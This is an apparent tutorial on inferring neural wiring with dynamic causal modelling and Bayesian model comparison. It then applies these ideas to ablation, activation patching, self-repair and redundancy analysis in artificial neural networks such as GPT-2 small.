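A wiring hypothesis specifies which entries of the matrices may differ from zero. In the frontal-lobe example, the four regions have twelve possible directed connections between them. Zeidman and colleagues allowed the eight that link the two regions within a hemisphere or matching regions across hemispheres. They fixed the other four, such as left ventral to right dorsal, at zero. The task could drive all four regions, while words and pictures could change only the regions' self-inhibition. According to the guide, this last restriction generally makes the parameters easier to identify.

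The two-module hypotheses can take the same form if the modules become regions 1 and 2 and the tasks X and Y become inputs.

| Wiring | Regions that X drives | Regions that Y drives | Connection from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| Split | 1 | 2 | Zero |
| Serial | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| Additive or redundant | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Zero |

The shared and serial hypotheses differ by one entry in *A*, and the shared and split hypotheses differ in *C*, but the additive and redundant hypotheses have the same pattern of entries. The state equation predicts the activity of the regions and has no term for how well the participant performs. Under this model, recordings from intact brains therefore can't show whether one region could maintain performance if the other were lost.

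### From neural activity to the scanner signal

An fMRI scanner does not measure *x*. Active neurons use oxygen and also trigger a signal that widens nearby blood vessels, which increases the inflow of fresh blood. The measured signal depends on the resulting blood volume and on how much of the blood has given up its oxygen. It peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after stimulation. DCM therefore has a second equation:

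*y* = *g*(*x*, *θ*ₕ) + noise

Here *y* is the recording, *g* is a model of this blood response, and *θ*ₕ contains its parameters, such as the time blood takes to pass through the vessels. The researcher fits these parameters for each region together with the connections. Without this step, a region with a slow blood response could appear to follow a region that it drives.

### Priors and fitting

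Every connection that a wiring allows has a normal prior with a mean of zero. In the default settings that the guide lists, the prior for a baseline connection between regions has a standard deviation of 0.125 Hz, so 90% of it lies between −0.21 and 0.21 Hz. The prior for a change in such a connection is eight times as wide. A forbidden connection has a prior with almost zero variance, which holds it at zero whatever the data. Two wirings of the same regions therefore differ only in their priors.

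Zeidman, Friston and Parr (2023) explain the fitting procedure in *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)*. The algorithm starts from the prior means and alternates between updating the model's parameters and updating the estimated noise level. Each update is meant to raise the free energy, the approximation to the log evidence. The algorithm stops when further steps would barely raise it. It returns a normal distribution over the parameters, including their covariances, and the final free energy, which is the score for the wiring.

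The procedure is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can stop at a local peak if the starting point is poor. In studies with several participants, researchers often restart each fit from the group's average parameters. Zeidman, Friston and Parr warn that variational methods tend to understate the uncertainty in parameters, and they recommend checking strongly non-linear models against random sampling.

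### Attention and the motion area V5

The primer demonstrates a full comparison with fMRI data from one participant in an experiment that Büchel and colleagues published in 1998. Participants watched white dots that either moved or stood still. In some trials with moving dots, they had to attend to the dots' speed. Area V5 of the visual cortex responds to motion, and it responded more strongly when participants paid attention. The primary visual cortex (V1), an earlier stage of visual processing, and the superior parietal cortex (SPC), a later one, also responded more strongly.

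*Dynamic causal modelling revisited* describes a one-person recording with a similar design, consisting of 400 scans taken 3.22 seconds apart, or about 21 minutes of data. In the attention blocks, the participant tried to detect changes in the speed of 250 moving dots, but the speed never changed. The moving dots were therefore the same with and without attention, so their speed could not explain a difference in the response.

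Zeidman, Friston and Parr compared two explanations for the effect of attention on V5:

- Bottom-up: attention strengthens the connection from V1 to V5.
- Top-down: attention changes the connection from SPC to V5.

The two models include the same three regions and differ only in where attention acts. In the attention matrix *B*, the bottom-up model allows a nonzero entry in V5's row and V1's column, and the top-down model allows one in V5's row and SPC's column.

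The free energy was −3277.61 for the bottom-up model and −3294.20 for the top-down model. The primer reports a log Bayes factor of 15.59, or about 5.9 million to one, in favour of the bottom-up model, but the two printed free energies differ by 16.59, which would be about 16 million to one. Either figure gives the bottom-up model a posterior probability of almost 1 if the two models are equally probable beforehand. In the bottom-up model, motion strengthened the connection from V1 to V5 by 0.52 Hz, and attention added another 0.17 Hz.

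This is strong evidence against the top-down model as specified. It is weaker evidence that attention acts on the connection from V1 to V5, because only two models were compared. Attention might instead reduce V5's self-inhibition, which would make V5 more responsive to all its inputs. In the example with regions 1 and 2, reduced self-inhibition produced the same steady activity as a stronger connection. If attention has that effect here, the bottom-up model could still beat the top-down model by a wide margin because it approximates the effect more closely. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2004), in *Comparing dynamic causal models*, recommended Bayes factors for this kind of comparison because conclusions from a single DCM depend on the connections it assumes.

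### Searching many wirings by pruning one

Fitting every possible wiring separately quickly becomes impractical as the number of regions grows. With *n* regions there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible directed connections, each of which can be present or absent. Three regions give 64 wirings, four give 4,096 and six give about a billion, without counting the choices of which connections each input might change.

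Friston, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Network discovery with DCM*, avoid most of this work by fitting only the fully connected model. They then estimate the evidence for each smaller wiring from that one fit, using a result called the Savage–Dickey density ratio. If *θ*ᵣ stands for the connections that the smaller wiring removes, then

ln p(*D* | smaller) − ln p(*D* | full) = ln p(*θ*ᵣ = 0 | *D*, full) − ln p(*θ*ᵣ = 0 | full)

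The right-hand side compares how plausible zero is after seeing the data with how plausible it was before. If the data made zero more plausible, removing the connections raises the evidence.

This works in the earlier ablation example. Under the hypothesis that both modules affect task Y, the prior density of A's effect at zero was 0.20. After the experiment, the effect had a posterior mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.89, which gives a density of 0.40 at zero. The ratio of posterior to prior density is two to one in favour of removing A's effect. Fitting "B only" and "both" separately gave the same answer.

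The formula also applies to the estimates that Zeidman and colleagues print for one participant in the frontal-lobe experiment. The connection from the left dorsal region to the right dorsal region was 0.57 Hz (standard deviation 0.08), and the reverse connection was −0.03 Hz (standard deviation 0.05). Removing the reverse connection would raise the log evidence by about 0.8, which slightly favours leaving it out. Removing the left-to-right connection would lower the log evidence by about 23. That figure is rough because it relies on the shape of a normal distribution seven standard deviations from its peak, but the connection clearly has to stay.

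Bayesian model reduction extends this idea to any models that differ only in their priors. It calculates the free energy and parameter estimates of the smaller model without another fit. Forbidding a connection means giving it a prior with zero variance, so the method applies to all wirings of the same regions.

Researchers have to consider connections jointly when pruning, for the same reason that single ablations can miss redundant components. Suppose the data determine only the sum of two connection strengths, estimated at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each strength has a prior standard deviation of 1. Removing either connection lowers the log evidence by only 0.6, because the other can account for the whole sum. Removing both lowers it by 196. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time could conclude that neither was needed. The strong correlation between the two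 estimates in the full model's posterior provides the information needed to avoid this mistake.

Friston and colleagues tested their search on simulated data before applying it to an attention-to-motion recording. They also left the experimental conditions out of the model and let each region's activity fluctuate by itself. The method can then be used on recordings of people at rest, but researchers can no longer use the known timing of a stimulus to help determine which region drives which.

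### The number of candidates and the quality of the fit

In a 2012 critique of DCM, Lohmann and colleagues objected to the huge number of possible models and the lack of a measure of absolute fit. Friston and colleagues replied in 2013. Both objections matter to anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere.

The first objection applies more strongly to open-ended searches than to tests of a few hypotheses. Zeidman and colleagues describe DCM as hypothesis-driven and ask researchers to state their hypotheses clearly before designing the experiment. If one theory predicts that attention acts on a particular connection and a rival theory predicts that it acts on another, comparing them is informative even though millions of other wirings are conceivable. But Friston and colleagues noted in 2011 that the number of models in DCM studies had grown enormously. Pruning makes larger searches computationally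 feasible, but it doesn't help if an important region is missing from the full model or if thousands of wirings have nearly the same evidence. The latter problem is another reason to compare families.

The second objection is that a Bayes factor only compares models with each other, so the winning model may still fit the data poorly. In the frontal-lobe example, the model explained on average only 17% of the variance in the participants' recordings (standard deviation 9 percentage points). Zeidman and colleagues were not surprised, because they had left the control conditions and rest periods out of the model. They were confident the data contained useful information, since most participants had parameters whose 90% intervals excluded zero.

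That is a reasonable defence of the parameters, but a large Bayes factor does not require a good fit. Suppose one model explains 5% of the variance in a series of 400 independent measurements and another explains 1%. With normally distributed noise, the difference in log likelihood is 200 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 8.25. Before any penalty for complexity, that favours the first model by nearly 4,000 to one, although it leaves 95% of the variance unexplained. Researchers should therefore report the variance explained along with the Bayes factor, and check whether the unexplained part contains a pattern related to the task, which could point to a missing region or connection.

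### Tests against known answers

The ranking can also depend on constants that the researcher does not estimate. *Influence of Resting Venous Blood Volume Fraction on Dynamic Causal Modeling* used data from a visual attention experiment to compare 17 wirings of four regions, which differed in where attention acted. Changing only the assumed share of venous blood in V5 at rest, from 2% to 4%, changed which wiring came first, and therefore the conclusion about attention. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the comparison with other plausible values, as with the width of a prior.

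For a real brain, the best check is to record the neurons directly. David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) did this in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, using rats with an inherited form of epilepsy. The rats' seizures last about 20 seconds, and earlier recordings had shown that they start in the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch around the mouth. The researchers scanned six rats and later recorded from electrodes inside the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum. The electrodes confirmed that the cortex was the driver. On average, its electrical spike came 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum.

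DCM identified the same driver from the scans. David and colleagues grouped the candidate wirings by the region where activity started, and the group starting in the somatosensory cortex had the most evidence in every rat. The results for single wirings were less reliable. In two of the rats, the best wiring started in the striatum, although in one of these its lead was below the usual threshold of 3 in log evidence. The best single wiring for all the rats together ranked first mainly because it scored very high in one animal.

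They also tried Granger causality, which treats one region as influencing another if its past activity improves predictions of the other's future activity. Applied directly to the scanner signal, it wrongly identified the striatum as the driver. Neurons in the somatosensory cortex led, but the blood response there was the slowest, about 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. When the researchers first removed the estimated effects of blood flow, Granger causality also identified the somatosensory cortex. The experiment therefore supports DCM's model of the blood response more directly than its way of ranking wirings. It is also a fairly easy case, with three regions and a strong signal that spreads from one place.

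Simulations allow a stricter check because the researcher knows the true model exactly. Thomas (2023), in *Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection using simulations*, points out that earlier simulations generated their data with the same equations that the method fitted. This probably made the method look better than it is. Thomas instead tested it on data from three increasingly realistic sources: a linear model of a small brain circuit, a non-linear version of the same model, and a network of individual spiking neurons.

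The tests used a version of DCM for electrical recordings such as EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp. This version fits the strength of the signal at each frequency, which requires linear equations. In the original non-linear circuit, stronger coupling turns noisy activity into a regular oscillation. The linear version of the circuit loses this transition, and its oscillations grow without limit when the coupling is strong enough. For model selection, Thomas imagined a drug that changes one property of the circuit, such as the size or duration of the neurons' responses, and compared 11 hypotheses about which property it changes.

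The method worked well on data from the linear circuit but much less well on data from the non-linear circuit and the spiking neurons, even though the parameter tests treated all but one value as known. Some parameters were impossible to separate even in the linear case. For example, two of the coupling strengths appear in the equations only as a product, like *a* and *b* in the serial wiring.

Thomas deliberately used a simple form of DCM with flat priors, and the candidates differed in a property of one circuit rather than in the connections between regions. The results therefore don't show how often a typical fMRI study selects the wrong wiring, but they do show that recovering the right answer from data generated by the model's own equations is not enough to validate the method. A more useful test generates data from a system that breaks the model's assumptions in the same way the real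 system does.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*. They train an artificial neural network to predict the next state of all brain regions from the previous three states. They then raise the activity of one region in this surrogate model and observe how its predictions for the other regions change. Repeating this for every region gives a complete map of directed influences, including whether each is excitatory or inhibitory. The researcher doesn't have to specify the equations or candidate wirings.

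In a test on simulated brain scans with 5 to 10 regions and nine wirings, the surrogate method was better than DCM and Granger causality at telling real connections from absent ones. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen real connection receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen absent one, was close to the perfect score of 1. Luo and colleagues also simulated a recurrent neural network that they could perturb directly. The influences they inferred from its activity correlated at 0.95 with the effects of those perturbations. In humans, the inferred influences resembled the way electrical stimulation of one area spreads to others.

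The comparison with DCM tested whether a method can detect individual connections. DCM is also used to choose between two stated explanations of an experimental effect, such as the two for attention and V5, and the comparison did not test this. For a larger simulation with 66 regions, Luo and colleagues report a comparison with Granger causality only. The accuracy of the map depends on how well the surrogate has learned the brain's dynamics, and larger networks needed more data. Even an accurate map gives a strength for every pair of regions rather than evidence for one wiring over another, so the researcher still has to decide how weak an influence must be to count as absent.

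## Interventions and what each kind can show

Neuroscientists mostly infer influence from recordings, because they can rarely set a region of a living human brain to a chosen level of activity. With an artificial network, researchers can set any activation to any value and rerun the network on the same input, so they can settle some questions that no number of recordings could.

### Why recordings leave ties

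Suppose the activations of modules A and B are normally distributed over many prompts, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.8. In one causal graph, A feeds B, and B equals 0.8 times A plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. In another graph, B feeds A by the same rule. Both graphs give the same joint distribution of activations, so with matching priors, the Bayes factor between them is 1 however many prompts the researcher records.

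Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among their variables. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C are equivalent, because in each A and C are independent given B. The graph A → B ← C is not equivalent to these, because in it A and C are independent but become dependent given B. Recordings can therefore rule out some graphs, but choosing among equivalent ones requires further assumptions. Dynamic causal modelling makes such assumptions in its equations for how activity changes over time.

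An intervention on A distinguishes the two graphs, which fit the observational data equally well. When the researcher sets A to 2, B averages 1.6 if A feeds B. If B feeds A, B still averages 0, because the intervention overrides B's effect on A. Selecting prompts on which A is 2 would not distinguish the graphs, since B averages 1.6 on those prompts under both.

In a transformer, the order of the layers rules out many causal arrows, because a later layer cannot feed an earlier one. A more common ambiguity is whether one module influences another or both share a common cause. A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7 may correlate because the first feeds the second, or because both respond to the same feature of the prompt. Changing the earlier head's activation affects the later head only if the earlier head influences it.

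### What replaces the activation

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value determines what the experiment tests. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common choices and proposes a new one, optimal ablation.

| Intervention | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
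| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | How much depends on the way it varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on a random other input | What happens if it carries information about the wrong input? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage | How well could the network do without its information about the input? |
| Activation patching | Its activation on a chosen contrasting input | Does it carry the difference between the two inputs? |

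Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on true statements and 11 on false ones. Setting it to zero exaggerates the "true" signal on every statement rather than removing it, because zero is far below 9. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 10, halfway between the two values. Resampling leaves the signal unchanged about half the time and reverses it otherwise.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For a pair of matched statements, one true and one false, let *m* be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations. Let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with *v* then gives the dose

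*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. In the example, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, while zero ablation gives +10 on true statements and −10 on false ones. In real models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose from zero or mean ablation varied from pair to pair and was large for pairs with little contrast. An experimenter who averages over prompts is therefore averaging over interventions of different strengths.

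Even a dose of 0, which sets the activation to its mean of 10, can mislead, because the network in the example never produces that value on a normal run. Suppose a later neuron responds to the distance from 10 in either direction. That distance is 1 on every normal run and 0 after mean ablation, so the output may change for a reason unrelated to truth or falsity. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from a misleading replacement "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

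Optimal ablation aims to minimise spoofing. It replaces the activation with the constant

*a*\* = argmin_*a* E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))],

where *M*(*X*) is the network's normal output, *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component set to *a*, and the loss *L* measures the difference. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random choice among constants cannot beat the best constant. Li and Janson search for *a*\* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the damage to the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the other methods attributed to missing information came from the replacement.

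Optimal ablation can also understate a component's role. If every prompt in a task needs the same signal from a component, a constant can supply that signal, and the component will look irrelevant. Mean ablation over the task's own prompts has the same weakness. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence.

Activation patching avoids many unnatural combinations by taking the replacement from a closely matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. However, it reveals only what differs between the two prompts, and a suitable match is hard to construct for some tasks. Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small using different ablation methods and compared each ranking with the one from patching. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A wiring hypothesis therefore needs to specify the replacement as well as the score. The choice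 of replacement also affects how well a whole circuit appears to perform.

### Redundancy after one ablation and after two

The earlier example of task Y used noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 for any effect. Suppose this time that ablating either A or B alone does not reduce performance. As before, single ablations cannot distinguish "redundant" from "no effect", so these two hypotheses have equal evidence.

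The experimenter then ablates both modules together, and the logit difference drops by 3. The table shows the log Bayes factors against "no effect" before and after this measurement, and the final posteriors if the six hypotheses have equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Predicted drops (A, B, both) | ln BF after two single ablations | ln BF after all three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0, 0, *r* | 0 | 2.80 | 64% |
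| A only | *a*, 0, *a* | −0.80 | 0.90 | 10% |
| B only | 0, *b*, *b* | −0.80 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Additive | *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* | −1.61 | 0.68 | 8% |
| Serial | *s*, *s*, *s* | −1.10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| No effect | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

"A only" remains possible because the measurements are noisy. Under that hypothesis, a single effect, estimated at 1.33, must account for both a drop of 0 and a drop of 3. Under the additive hypothesis, each effect is estimated at 0.92 and the rest is attributed to noise. Redundancy is now favored over "no effect" by about 16 to one, but over "A only" by less than seven to one, so the experimenter would want to repeat the measurements.

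### Single and combined lesions in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined ablations in a network small enough to examine in full. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it played weakly but well enough for ablations to cause a measurable drop in score.

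They first disabled every neuron and every connection one at a time, averaging 512 trials of 16 games for each. Among the neurons, two inputs labelled −1 and −9 mattered most. Among the connections, the one from neuron 0 to itself mattered most, and cutting it alone crippled the network. Yet removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including that one, had little effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and input −4 excites it. The loop inhibits neuron 0, which lets the player take other actions. Without the loop, neuron 0 dominates and the player mostly does nothing. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores normal play, because neuron 0 no longer receives that excitation. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. In a famous case, the Sprague effect, a second brain lesion partly or fully reverses the deficit that the first one caused.

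If A is the loop and B is the connection from −4, ablating A alone is harmful, but ablating B alone or both together is harmless. None of the five wirings for two modules predicts this result. An experimenter who compared only those five would have to check the winning wiring's predictions to notice the problem.

To summarise many combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, had introduced this use of them. The researcher starts with everything ablated, restores the parts one by one in a random order, and records how much the score changes when each part returns. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

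*γ*ᵢ = (1/*N*!) Σ_*R* [*v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*))]

Here *N* is the number of parts, *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of parts restored before part *i* in order *R*, and *v* gives the score when only a given set of parts is working. The 51 connections alone have about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which gave about 70,000 distinct combinations in total. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and most of its value came from the loop. Input −4 had a negative value because of its connection to neuron 0.

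Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations gave biased results. But single ablations and Shapley values measure different things. Someone who wants to delete neuron 0 from the intact network needs the single ablation, which correctly predicts little harm. A Shapley value averages over networks in which many other parts are missing, and those networks may behave unlike the intact one.

Shapley values do not identify the wiring either. In the two-module example, each module has a value of 50 under both the redundant and the serial hypotheses. This is because each module is equally likely to be restored first or second, and the whole score returns with the first module under the redundant hypothesis and with the second under the serial one. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires a separate measure of interaction. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated one for every pair of connections by comparing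 the pair's value with each member's value when the other was missing. For two modules, this measure equals the index *I* with the opposite sign, so it is negative for redundancy and positive for serial wiring. The interaction between the loop and the connection from −4 was strongly positive.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The inhibitory loop evolved in a tiny network, but compensation after ablation also occurs in language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found an early case in 2022, the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported a similar effect for whole attention layers, where a later layer appeared to take over the function of the one they ablated.

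"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logits. The total effect is the change in the logits after ablating the layer, including any response from later layers. The two measures were much less correlated than expected. The gap between a component's direct and total effects has since become a common measure of self-repair, the tendency of the rest of the network to compensate for an ablation.

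Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the compensation was incomplete. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that standard tests of an explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, an assumption that self-repair violates.

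Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network, even if the researcher knows its activation, its effect when ablated alone and how sensitive the output is to it. This is a general version of the tie between "redundant" and "no effect". Their solution is to ablate a known set of main components first. They then ablate every other component in turn and measure how much its effect has grown. For two modules and ordinary drops in score, the growth in B's effect after removing A is

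[*d*(AB) − *d*(A)] − *d*(B),

which is the interaction index *I*. For larger sets, the change in a component's effect includes every interaction between it and the removed components, without the researcher having to test each combination.

When Gong and colleagues removed three Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads by growth. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result was specific to the Name Movers.

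Some of this agreement was expected, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified the backup heads by their effects after a similar ablation. A more independent test removed the Name Movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The method performed less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of repair.

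Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component that appears to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing it, rather than switching on as a backup, and that ablation removes the cause of its opposition. Suppose A adds 5 to the logit difference and B subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, so the intact difference is 3. Ablating A lowers it to 0, a drop of 3 rather than 5, because B's opposition disappears too. B seems to have compensated for a loss of 2, although it cannot perform the task. The interaction index is +2, as it might be with partial redundancy. Ablating B alone distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the logit difference by 2 here but would leave it unchanged if B were redundant.

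To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contribution of other components. If a component switches on only when the main signal is lost, its contribution should stay level and then jump. If it is always coupled to the main signal, its contribution should change steadily:

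*E*(*λ*) = *c* + *γλ*

where *c* is the part that does not depend on the dose and *γ* is the strength of the coupling. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on indirect object identification followed the same rule, and all seven were opposing heads.

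The evidence covers a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers chose the components in the four larger models for their connection to words such as "true" and "false". But results from Gong and colleagues also fit a continuous response better than a switch. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact network, and their contribution grew gradually to 1.68 as all three Name Movers were removed.

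Another proposed cause of self-repair is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one component can shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies the others. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to this effect, but it seems to matter little in the newer experiments. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, and when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

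These explanations correspond to different wirings. In the simplest redundant wiring, A and B work in parallel, with no arrow between them. If B responds to the main signal from A, the wiring needs an arrow from A to B. Recording B's activation while changing A would reveal this arrow, as it would in the serial wiring.

### Removing parts and restoring them

Activation patching can run in two directions. In noising, the researcher starts from a normal run and replaces one activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. In denoising, the researcher starts from the corrupted run and restores one normal activation. Chen and colleagues used both directions to sort connections into their AND, OR and ADDER gates. The table shows how this works for two modules that together account for the whole score.

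| Combination | Loss when noising removes A | Recovery when denoising restores A |
|---|---|---|
| AND (as in serial) | 100 | 0 |
| OR (as in redundant) | 0 | 100 |
| ADDER (60% from A) | 60 | 60 |

Chen and colleagues classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. Denoising can detect redundancy one connection at a time because the corrupted run has already disabled the alternatives. Running both searches takes about twice as long as running one, whereas testing all combinations of *N* components takes 2^*N* runs.

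They also tried the method on a practical problem, removing a language model's ability to reproduce harmful responses. The model's accuracy on this task was originally 92.7%. It fell to 29% and 31% after they removed the circuits found by two existing methods, which used only noising, and to 13% after they removed the circuit found with both directions. They call this a toy experiment, but the result is consistent with noising having missed some of the substitutes.

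The classification depends on where the researcher sets the threshold for an effect. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear in only one list and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of connections in each search. They also acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist. The method would misclassify two connections in the Space Invaders network. Cutting the inhibitory loop changes the play, but restoring it when the connection from −4 is also missing does not, so the loop would count as an AND connection. The connection from −4 would show the opposite pattern and count as OR, although neither can substitute for the other.

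### Choosing the next intervention

Grouping components into modules makes it possible to ablate every combination when a hypothesis has few modules. Five modules have 31 combinations, and ten have 1,023. With more modules, the researcher has to choose which combinations to run. Shapley values use a random sample, while conditional co-ablation starts from a known set and needs two runs per candidate plus two reference runs, or 284 runs for 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small.

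A researcher with explicit hypotheses can instead choose the intervention with the greatest expected information gain, the approach that Méloux and colleagues suggested for explanations of networks. For each possible intervention *e*, the researcher predicts the results *y* under every hypothesis and calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each result:

gain(*e*) = *U*(*D*) − E_*y*[*U*(*D*, *y*)]

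*U* is the entropy of the posterior in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. It is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The expectation weights each result by its predicted probability, averaged over the hypotheses.

In the running example, suppose "redundant" and "no effect" are the only hypotheses left and are equally probable. Repeating either single ablation has an expected gain of 0 bits, because both hypotheses predict the same results. The expected gain is 0.17 bits from one double ablation and 0.51 bits from ten. Even ten don't guarantee certainty, because the prior allows a redundant pair to have a joint effect close to zero, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

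The best intervention to run next depends on the results so far. After the double ablation reduces performance by 3, "A only" becomes a stronger alternative to "redundant" than "no effect" is. "A only" now predicts that ablating A alone again will reduce performance by about 1.3, while "redundant" still predicts no reduction. Repeating the single ablation is therefore informative now, although it was useless for the earlier comparison.

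Expected information gain measures only how well an experiment should distinguish among the hypotheses on the researcher's list. In the Space Invaders network, a researcher who considered only the five wirings might never choose the experiment that reveals the paradoxical effect. A sensible precaution is to use some of the runs to test randomly chosen combinations and check whether any listed hypothesis predicted the results.

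## Shared and separate components found in trained networks

Several research groups have asked whether a trained network performs two tasks with the same components or with different ones. Most of their experiments compare the shared and split hypotheses, and few could have detected redundancy.

### Double dissociation

In neuropsychology, the standard evidence for separate functions is a double dissociation, in which damage to A harms task X but not task Y, and damage to B harms Y but not X. Showing only that ablating A harms X but not Y isn't enough, since both tasks may depend on A and X may suffer first because it is harder. That explanation fails if ablating B harms Y but not X. In the table for two modules, only the split row predicts both results.

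*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes such a test in a vision network. The network had learned to distinguish each image from all others without category labels. Some of its units responded selectively to faces and others to scenes. Setting the face units to zero caused different recognition errors from setting the scene units to zero. The network had no output for categories, so the researchers first added a readout that turned its activations into category judgements. The dissociation therefore applies to the network and the readout together.

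A single process can also produce a double dissociation. Suppose a network judges statements by computing one number, and answers "true" if it is positive and "false" if it is negative. Component A adds 3 for every statement and component B subtracts 3, so neither carries any information about the statement. The rest of the network adds 1 for true statements and subtracts 1 for false ones. Task X is to recognise true statements and task Y is to recognise false ones. Setting A to zero makes the network call every statement false, so it fails X and passes Y. Setting B to zero makes it call every statement true, so it passes X and fails Y.

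Two further experiments would expose this. Setting both components to zero restores both tasks, but under the split hypothesis both would fail. Mean ablation of either component changes nothing, because each is constant.

A score with a threshold, such as accuracy, can make components that two tasks partly share look separate. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference on task X and 2 on task Y, component B adds 2 on X and 3 on Y, and the rest of the network subtracts 2.5 on both. Ablating A lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to −0.5 on X and to 0.5 on Y, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on X and doesn't change on Y. Ablating B does the reverse. Each ablation therefore harms both tasks, but accuracy falls on only one. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites research showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations based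 on them, can give biased results.

### How researchers measure overlap

Instead of starting with two modules, a researcher can search for the circuit behind each task and compare the two circuits. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity:

IoU(*C*₁, *C*₂) = |*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂| / |*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂|

If two circuits have 100 connections each and 20 in common, their intersection over union (IoU) is 20/180, or 0.11. The IoU depends heavily on the circuits' relative sizes. If one circuit is four times as large as the other, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore also divides the intersection by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 whenever the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

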